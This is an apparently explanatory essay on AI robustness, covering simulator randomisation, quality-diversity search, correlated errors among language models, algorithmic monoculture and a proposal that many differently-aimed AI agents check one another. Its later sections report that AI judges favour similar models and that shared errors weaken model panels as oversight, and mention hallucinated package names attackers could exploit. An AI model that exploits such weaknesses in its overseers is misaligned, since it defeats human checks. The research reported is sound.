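G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 600 steps further on counts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of its value. For a robot that acts ten times a second, that is only a minute away. Moving γ closer to 1 extends the horizon but can slow learning.

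Training usually consists of separate episodes, each with a fresh start. A robot may learn to work slightly faster in a way that wears out its motors, because the next episode begins with new ones.

Training usually aims for the highest expected reward, which ignores how much results vary. Suppose a fast method earns a robot 1 per cent more per episode than a careful one, but in each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the robot and earning nothing. The fast method still has the higher expected reward per episode, but a real robot that used it for 1,000 episodes would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The arithmetic mean is misleading here for the same reason it is misleading for a population whose growth compounds.

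Researchers can partly address these problems by rewarding an agent for its worst results instead of its average, or by training it on many tasks so that it learns how to learn. Lehman and colleagues accept that such methods are useful, but object that a designer still has to specify what can vary. An agent that trains on a fixed family of tasks may learn only to recognise which of those tasks it faces. The disagreement is about whether training on the variations people specify also prepares a system for those they left out.

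### Varying the simulator at random

Training a robot in a simulator is faster and safer than on real equipment, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulator at random instead of perfecting it. In an early test, Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained neural networks to locate objects on a table from a single camera image (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017).

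For each training image, the computer randomly chose the positions of the objects, the lighting and the camera angle, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. It covered every surface with unrealistic plain colours, gradients or checks. Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variation, the real world would look like another version of the simulator. The networks located objects in real photographs with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation.

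Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe how OpenAI automated the choice of what range to cover:

1. Training begins in one simulated environment, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Each setting, such as friction, gravity or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit, which start out equal.
3. The program repeatedly picks a setting, fixes it at one of its limits and draws the others at random from their ranges.
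4. If the simulated hand does well at that limit, the program widens the range. If it does badly, the program narrows the range.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from about 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

Randomisation made the network that estimated the cube's orientation slightly less accurate in simulation, where it was trained, but far more accurate on real images. Its error rose from about 4 degrees to 6.5 in simulation and fell from about 129 degrees to 8 on real images.

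OpenAI also tested the hand on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target positions. The table shows the average number of targets the hand reached before failing.

| Training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

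The first two versions did about equally well in simulation, so testing them there would not have shown which one could cope with the real hand. Each figure for the real hand comes from only ten trials, and the last version also had more computing power. An older version with hand-tuned ranges had averaged 18.8 on the real hand, but only 4.0 after OpenAI modified the hand and its surroundings.

In the best Rubik's cube results, the hand completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two out of ten trials. In those trials, sensors inside the cube tracked how its faces were turned. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the scramble.

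The researchers then tried disturbances that were not used in training. They put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several moves each time, although the researchers did not measure how much worse it did. These are better tests of unforeseen conditions than the scramble, but a glove mostly changes friction and shape, which had both varied in training.

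Part of the explanation is that the system had a memory, and varied training had led it to learn about its situation as it went along. In simulation, its later moves were faster than its early ones. When the researchers disabled a joint partway through, failures jumped and then became less frequent, though the system never fully recovered.

### The limits of randomisation

Domain randomisation is now standard for humanoid robots, according to *FADA* (2026). In *Push the Limit* (2026), for instance, a robot learns to sprint in a simulator with rough, wavy and sloping ground, and a jolt every 5 to 10 seconds changes its speed by up to a metre per second. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to language models that use software tools, training them with garbled text, temporary tool failures and irrelevant tools that they have to ignore.

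Someone still has to choose what to vary, and the choice matters. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares the effects of varying five factors when training robot arms. Varying the table's height and the camera's position helped more than varying the background, the lighting and the clutter on the table. Varying all five worked best. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues had kept their simulated table at one height, so their networks were not trained on other heights.

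Even an automatic method can widen only the ranges of settings on its list, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If λ stands for those settings and J(π, λ) for the reward that behaviour π earns under them, training maximises the average

E[J(π, λ)]

over the ranges. Conditions outside them have no weight, so a system could fail completely there without lowering its training score. It may still cope, if what it has learned carries over, but nothing in the training ensures this.

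Sometimes the simulator leaves out an effect. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a four-legged robot for which random variation in the physics was not enough. Its designers first had to improve their model of the motors. Cloth and other soft objects are harder still, because their shapes can change in many ways. In one experiment, a robot trained on varied simulations succeeded at the easiest cloth task about 90 per cent of the time but at diagonal folding only about 40 per cent. He and Xu conclude that varying the simulator more widely helps least with such objects, though the experiments differ too much for a firm ranking.

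Wide variation in training can also make a robot too cautious. A robot trained for slippery floors and heavy loads may move more slowly than necessary on a dry floor with no load. It resembles a conservative bet-hedger. This caution is worthwhile when the conditions are unknown and failure would do great harm, but otherwise it wastes performance.

### Keeping other solutions in reserve

Quality-diversity search looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. A common method, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions into cells by how they behave. The program picks a solution from its archive, alters it at random and tests the result. It keeps the new solution if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the one already there. A slow robot gait can therefore stay in the archive if no faster gait uses the legs in a similar way.

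Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used such an archive to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They sorted gaits by the share of time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg. By simulating millions of gaits, the search filled about 13,000 of the 15,625 (5⁶) possible cells.

When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. It then adjusts its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so a single failure can lower the predicted speeds of many gaits. The search ends when a gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the archive.

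A standard gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but at only 0.04 with one leg missing. The robot then found another gait that reached 0.21. Across four kinds of damage, it typically took about eight tries and just over a minute to find a gait that worked. When the researchers searched without the archive, they found none that worked.

Nobody had to plan for a missing leg. The researchers got similar results when they sorted gaits by six features chosen at random from a list of 63, so the results don't seem to depend on sorting by leg use, which might suit a robot whose legs are about to break. Keeping alternative gaits also did not reduce the robot's performance while it was undamaged, because it stored them in memory and used one at a time, whereas a plant with dormant seeds loses growth in every good year.

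The method needs an archive that contains a suitable solution and a robot that can survive several bad tries. A walking robot can stumble eight times, but an aircraft that has lost part of a wing may not get a second attempt.

Researchers now apply quality-diversity search to language models too. Reinforcement learning makes these models more accurate but tends to narrow their range of solutions. To counter this, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, built an archive of correct answers before training a model to turn questions into database queries. They kept showing the model these answers during training, giving this part of the training a weight of 5 per cent.

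Every training method compared raised the share of questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt from 25 per cent to more than 50. But with 128 attempts, the models trained by three of the four methods without an archive solved fewer questions than the untrained model. The model trained with an archive solved slightly more, and it kept 62 per cent of the untrained model's correct strategies, compared with 34 to 39 per cent for the other methods.

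The archive also helped on unfamiliar material. On databases that were not in the training data, the model solved 93 per cent of questions within 128 attempts, while no other trained version exceeded 87. It also improved at mathematics, which was not part of the training. On ambiguous questions, it found queries for both meanings 27 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the best of the other trained versions. The untrained model did so 37 per cent of the time, so training still reduced variety somewhat. The experiment used a small model, with about 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

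These archives still depend on someone deciding which differences count. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a language model for much of that decision. The model helps define success and the features that distinguish one way of handling an object from another. This reduces the designer's work, but the search still covers only the features the model generates.

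### Searching for new problems

An archive of solutions is useful only if someone sets problems that require different ones. Open-ended search generates both the problems and the solutions. Lehman and colleagues give the example of POET, an algorithm that keeps generating new challenges for its agents, much as researchers write new tests when AI systems master the old ones.

*DéjàQ* (2026) applies a version of this to language models. It keeps an archive of questions, alters them to create new ones, and retains those that score best within each category. The questions change as the model learns, so they stay hard but solvable. With a fixed set, the model eventually masters the easy questions and learns little from those far beyond its ability.

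The new questions still fall within a fixed grid of categories, and each needs an answer that a program can check. Many unforeseen problems fit no existing category and have no known answer. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended search has so far helped agents mostly with new versions of familiar tasks. Nobody has built a simulated world that keeps producing new forms of life as evolution has. Lehman and colleagues consider such worlds promising but have no evidence that agents from them would cope better with real surprises.

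A fair test needs challenges from outside the search that produced the system. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight for control of a computer's memory and tests them against human-written opponents that were not used in the search. Success against these opponents is better evidence that the programs can handle the unforeseen than success against opponents from the same search, but the test doesn't cover changes to the rules of the game, which stay fixed.

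### How far broad data can go

Lehman and colleagues concede that language models do well in many situations their developers never listed. They attribute this to training on a large part of the internet, which contains something similar to nearly all everyday tasks. If the data are broad enough, they may include examples similar to most situations that developers did not foresee.

Some results with robots suggest that variety in training helps. In a 2025 study described by He and Xu, Lin and colleagues found that robots coped better with new places when they had trained with more different places and objects. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough varied examples for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time in places it had never seen. In another 2025 study, a walking program trained on about 1,000 simulated bodies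 could control two real robots that it had not trained on.

Variety can also mislead a system. If each part of the data is narrow and very different from the rest, a robot may learn to recognise which part a scene comes from instead of learning the task. In a warning about the evidence in general, He and Xu report that they examined the main claim in each of 185 papers and found only 15 that both isolated the source of the improvement and reported how much results varied. They found no independent replications.

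Tests on tasks that are new to a model are harder to interpret. The ARC benchmark consists of puzzles that look simple to people but resemble little in a model's training data. Lehman and colleagues cite it as a weakness of language models, but qualify this with "until recently" because OpenAI's o3 model had just achieved a breakthrough score. They call the failures of current models a moving target, and several of their examples come from models that are now years out of date. A high score doesn't prove that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks either, since developers can prepare for a type of puzzle once it is public.

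Their driving example is also still unresolved. Self-driving taxis already operate in many American cities (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more*, 2026). In September 2026, Uber and Wayve began offering self-driving rides in London. A licensed driver stays at the wheel, and the city's transport authority approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, 2026).

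Wayve's expansion abroad may be more informative than its London launch, which does not test a move from American roads to British ones because the company is British. *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (Pandey, 2026) reports plans to use the system in 12 markets, and Wayve is testing how well it generalises around the world (Wayve, 2026). To judge how well it does, one would need to know how much local driving the system trained on first and how often a person had to intervene.

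Americans who drive in Britain know to keep left because somebody has told them, so a fair comparison with human drivers should give a car's software the same information. Companies have little reason to run the strict version of the test. If a system needs British data to drive safely in Britain, they can collect some. A taxi service can succeed this way without being ready for anything its developers didn't foresee.

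### What evolution pays for its robustness

Lehman and colleagues believe that even a nuclear war would be unlikely to end evolution on Earth. But evolution continues even when whole lineages die out, as trilobites did after more than 200 million years. That kind of robustness isn't enough for a passenger in a self-driving car, who needs that particular car to handle unforeseen conditions.

The zebra mussel example also suffers from survivorship bias, because people are less likely to notice a species that reached the Great Lakes in ballast water and died there without clogging any pipes. In the simulations by Botero and colleagues, even a small change often drove populations extinct if it required a new kind of response.

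Computer simulation can provide some of the time that evolution needed. OpenAI's robot hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months. But a simulator contains only what its designers built into it. Problems that nobody foresaw arise in the real world, where every failure has real consequences. Filtering out variants that fail is therefore safest in simulation, where it is least able to reveal those problems. Filtering also requires variants that differ from one another, but companies usually release many copies of one model, which can all fail together.

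Lehman and colleagues suggest ways to prepare AI systems for situations nobody foresaw. Researchers could train many different solutions to ordinary tasks, then discard those that fail on unusual cases written by people or language models. They could also train competing language models on text in the order people wrote it, and keep those that cope best with each new period. The models would then face surprises that researchers did not have to invent, and a failure would harm nobody. Lehman and colleagues have not tested this proposal. If researchers reused the same history many times, they might simply select models that suited it.

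A system can also be safer without being able to solve the new problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent that imitates an expert detect when its environment has changed too much for it to act reliably, and stop. The method's statistical guarantee doesn't require anyone to specify the size or form of the change in advance. Lehman and colleagues count failing gracefully as a kind of robustness, so this would meet part of what they ask for. But they point out that a system can recognise a new situation without being able to work out how to respond to it. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash.

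## Are today's AI models different enough to cover for one another's errors?

If all copies of a model can fail together, one precaution is to consult a different company's model as well. Developers already average estimates from several models, take votes among the models and have one model check another's work. These methods depend on the models making different mistakes.

### How disagreement helps a group

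When models estimate a number, an exact formula gives the benefit of averaging them. Let fᵢ be the estimate of member i, f̄ the group's average and y the true value. Then

(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The group's squared error is its members' average squared error minus their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) call this disagreement "ambiguity" in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. The formula holds because each member's error is its difference from the group's average plus the group's own error. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members leaves no cross term, because the differences add up to zero.

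The table applies the formula to three groups of estimates when the true value is 10.

| Three estimates | Group's average | Average member's squared error | Disagreement | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 8, 11, 20 | 13 | 35 | 26 | 9 |

In the first group, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The average member of the second group is only slightly worse, but all three make the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The third group is the first with the 14 replaced by a 20. This raises the disagreement by 20 but the average member's error by 28, so the group does worse. Disagreement helps only if it doesn't come from making the members less accurate.

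Disagreement can't be negative, so by this measure a group is never worse than its average member, though it can be worse than its best member. In the third group, for example, the model that answered 11 would have done better alone.

### Wrong in the same way

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on 12,032 questions, this happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, it happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99.8 per cent of their shared errors, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

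Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

These chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally tempting. But test-writers often include a wrong answer that looks right, and people might choose it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may be drawn to some wrong answers because they are closer to the truth. The models' errors do overlap, but some of that overlap may come from the questions.

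Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Two unrelated models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right 81 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues therefore measured

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

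which is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. They compared each model with others of similar ability from different developers. On both sets of questions, similarity rose with ability. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to be the main reason for the trend.

This similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

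*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds similar overlap in law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, though not on the same questions.

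Shared errors can also help attackers. Language models writing programs sometimes tell the user to install a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 104 package names that all five had invented. An attacker who managed to register one of those names could put harmful code in the package and reach users of all five models.

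### What a panel of models is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for counting independent bets to a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled the pairs, and Kohli counted the most common human label for each pair as correct.

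The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On two other sets of questions the figures were 2.4 and 2.5, while Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority readings. But on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

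Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar of all. Across the three sets of questions, the panel beat its best member once, by 0.2 percentage points, and lost to it twice, by 2.5 and 6.5 points. As with voting among programs, a panel is still useful when nobody knows which member is best.

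Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter, as independent models would. All three could still fail together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this share directly for 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 per cent. A vote cannot recover an answer that no member gave, so any panel drawn from the 67 could get at most about 95 per cent of these problems right.

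The best single model scored 84 per cent. Switching between models could in principle improve on that, but someone would have to know which model to trust on each problem. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, on a smaller set of 15 models and easier tests. None did reliably better than always using the best single model.

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because in a large group of models, some will guess correctly. When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 questions that no model got right.

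Accuracy can matter more than difference, as in the formula for averages. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Lowering each model's error rate to 17 per cent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 8.0 per cent.

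Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 models from five families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When they read the internal activity a second way, pairing across families again lowered the correlation, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

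They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each accept both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share an error whichever claim is true. In the models' written answers, this check detected 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors. It misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

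### When there is no right answer

Different models often give similar answers even to questions without a single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests included writing a motto or a product description. They used a program to score how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 meaning the same. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request they report, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

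Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the pairs in one of the original tests. The excess similarity is real, but much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

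They also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 81 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team had human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people on creative tasks. It found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

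### Why models resemble one another

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text, much of it from the internet, and many use similar designs and training methods. Some train a model partly on another model's output (distillation), which can pass on the first model's mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues attribute hidden links between model families to shared text, distillation and similar methods of tuning behaviour.

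Tuning may also narrow the range of answers. After a model has learned from text, developers usually tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If most raters like the same kind of answer, models from different companies may converge on it. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between ability and similarity among models tuned to follow instructions. However, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces similar outputs to base models, which have not yet been tuned this way, so changing the tuning alone may not restore variety.

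Better models might also become alike because they learn the same real patterns. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models behaved more alike in a financial task. It suggests both this explanation and preference tuning, but tests neither. Learning the same patterns would explain why good models share correct answers, but it is less clear why they would also share wrong ones, unless the questions they still get wrong are misleading to anyone who has learned those patterns.

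Researchers have not established how much each cause contributes, partly because companies keep their training data secret. Knowing this would help developers decide what to change. A new architecture, for example, would do little if the shared cause is data. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough.

### Can one model stand in for several?

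A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Taking a vote among many answers corrects occasional errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, with enough answers, the vote is right on exactly those questions where the model's most common answer is right.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong answers. The right answer is the most common, so a vote over many samples will almost always choose it. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time, the vote will almost always choose that answer, and adding samples will make the error more likely.

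Different models may have different misconceptions, so they can sometimes correct errors that repeated samples of one model would keep making. Sampling one model repeatedly is like a plant leaving to chance which of its seeds lie dormant. Chance can vary the mix of types the plant produces, but it doesn't add a new type.

Chen tested models of similar accuracy on hard multiple-choice questions. Errors correlated at 0.80 between samples of the best model and at 0.42 between different models. A group of three different models scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average than three samples of the best one, and scored higher in all 60 random divisions of the data. On mathematics problems the advantage was 2 points, which could be due to chance.

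The advantage disappears if the other models are much worse. Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, whatever their quality. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on the harder questions and 2 points below on the easier ones. When one model is clearly best, sampling it several times may be better.

Rewording the request can bring out answers that a model seldom gives. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the new wording mostly shifted answers among ideas the models already produced.

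### One algorithm in many institutions

A shared model can also affect people who never use it, such as job applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can be worse off if they adopt the same algorithm, even when the algorithm is more accurate than their own staff and conditions are normal.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, one excellent, one fair and one poor, and both want the excellent one. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a shared algorithm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. As a result, the staff at each firm rank the excellent candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent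 of the time.

The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 43.7 per cent chance, compared with 44.2 per cent if both had relied on their staff. For instance, when the algorithm wrongly puts the fair candidate first, the first firm hires that person and the second gets only the algorithm's next choice, whereas separate staff would give the second firm a fresh opinion.

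The loss in this example is small, and it would disappear if the algorithm were somewhat more accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

One worry is that the same applicants will be rejected everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether this happens more often when decision-makers build their systems from shared parts. Sharing training data reliably made it more common, while sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results.

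Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. The firms were all hiring for the same kind of job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If every firm uses the same model, three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, would get none. With 20 different language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the models' similarity also removed much of the protection that 20 independent opinions might have given.

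However, firms usually keep looking until they fill their vacancies. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so about the same number found work whether or not the firms shared a model. When all the firms used one model, the successful applicants received more offers and got jobs they liked better. Applying to many firms also helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worst with a single model chosen at random and best with the latest models from different companies, which were accurate but fairly similar.

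Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and conclude that the remaining objections have some force but are not decisive in general. The simulations support a narrower concern, that a shared mistake matters most to someone every institution rejects for the same bad reason, and that an average over all applicants can hide that person's loss.

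Institutions may be able to reduce this risk without using less accurate models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, several models can be equally accurate yet reach different decisions about particular people. Ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety, so developers may need to aim for it.

### One driver in many cars

Driverless taxis show both the danger and the advantages of identical copies. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time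 that year.

When one human driver misreads a road closure, we learn little about whether the next driver will. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one makes a mistake, the others may make it too in similar conditions. An error in one place is therefore a reason to suspend the whole fleet, which can leave passengers in every city without the service.

The fleet nevertheless has a much better average safety record than human drivers. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. For every 100 such crashes that people would have had, Waymo's cars had 18, so a shared flaw would have to cause another 82 to cancel the benefit. Replacing the software in some cars with a less safe design for the sake of variety could easily injure more people than it protected.

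But a record of ordinary crashes can't rule out a rare flaw that would affect thousands of cars on the same day. The company also produced the analysis itself, and the average does not show how the cars handle unusual freeway closures.

A single design is easier to repair because one correction can reach every car, whereas nobody can retrain all human drivers overnight. But the company has to find the correction first, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. In the meantime Waymo could limit where the cars drove, and a week after the ban they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A faulty correction could also spread to the whole fleet, as CrowdStrike's update did, unless the company tried it on a few cars first.

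## Would many different AI systems be safer than one?

Driverless taxis with the same software can all make the same mistake. Researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act consistently with human values, also worry about systems whose aims conflict with people's. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can guarantee that an AI system will act on human values, so people should keep many AI agents with differing aims. The agents would compete with and check one another, and those whose aims are closest to human interests could join forces to stop any one agent from dominating.

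They call this variety "agentic neurodivergence". It is planned and doesn't require randomness. One agent might pursue the greatest overall benefit, another might obey fixed rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. The plan has no central controller, because a controller would be one more agent that nobody could fully control.

### What undecidability rules out

The proposal starts from the claim that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, which accompanies the paper, gives a proof based on Alan Turing's halting problem:

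1. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.
2. Take any program and build an AI agent that runs it in the background. The agent's answers keep changing while the program runs and settle once it stops.
3. A test that could tell whether any agent's answers will settle could therefore also tell whether any program will stop.
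4. Turing's result rules out such a test.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. They infer that a general AI will sometimes have to rely on rules of thumb, with unpredictable results, and that any system supervising it will have the same limitation.

The halting argument shows that no single test can classify every possible agent correctly, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. A program that always answers "no" has obviously settled. Engineers can prove things about useful programs too, as Gerwin Klein and colleagues did in 2009 when they published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. Engineers can also prove limits on a system without understanding all of it. If a simple circuit cuts the power whenever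 a robot arm exceeds a set speed, the limit holds whatever AI steers the arm, as long as the circuit works.

A safety test may also return "don't know". Turing's result rules out only a test that always returns "safe" or "unsafe" and is always right. A regulator could approve only systems proved safe, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones.

An agent that settles isn't necessarily safe, since it can settle into a harmful habit, and an agent can keep changing its answers without ever harming anyone. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or all lack. So there is also no general test for harmful output, but it may still be possible to prove whether a particular system produces it.

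Today's language models are hard to verify because they contain billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody fully understands. A model that can write only a limited number of words always stops, so Turing's result doesn't rule out checking every answer it could give, but there are far too many to check.

Undecidability also gives no reason to prefer many agents to one. A group of interacting agents is itself a computation, so no general test can tell, for every such group, whether it will stay balanced. The supplement concludes that steering an AI is as impossible as predicting it, although the proposal depends on agents steering one another. Hector Zenil, the senior author, says in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* that agents can influence one another without central control. Both statements can be true if "impossible" means that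 no method works on every agent, but in that case people may also be able to steer a particular AI.

### Ten debates

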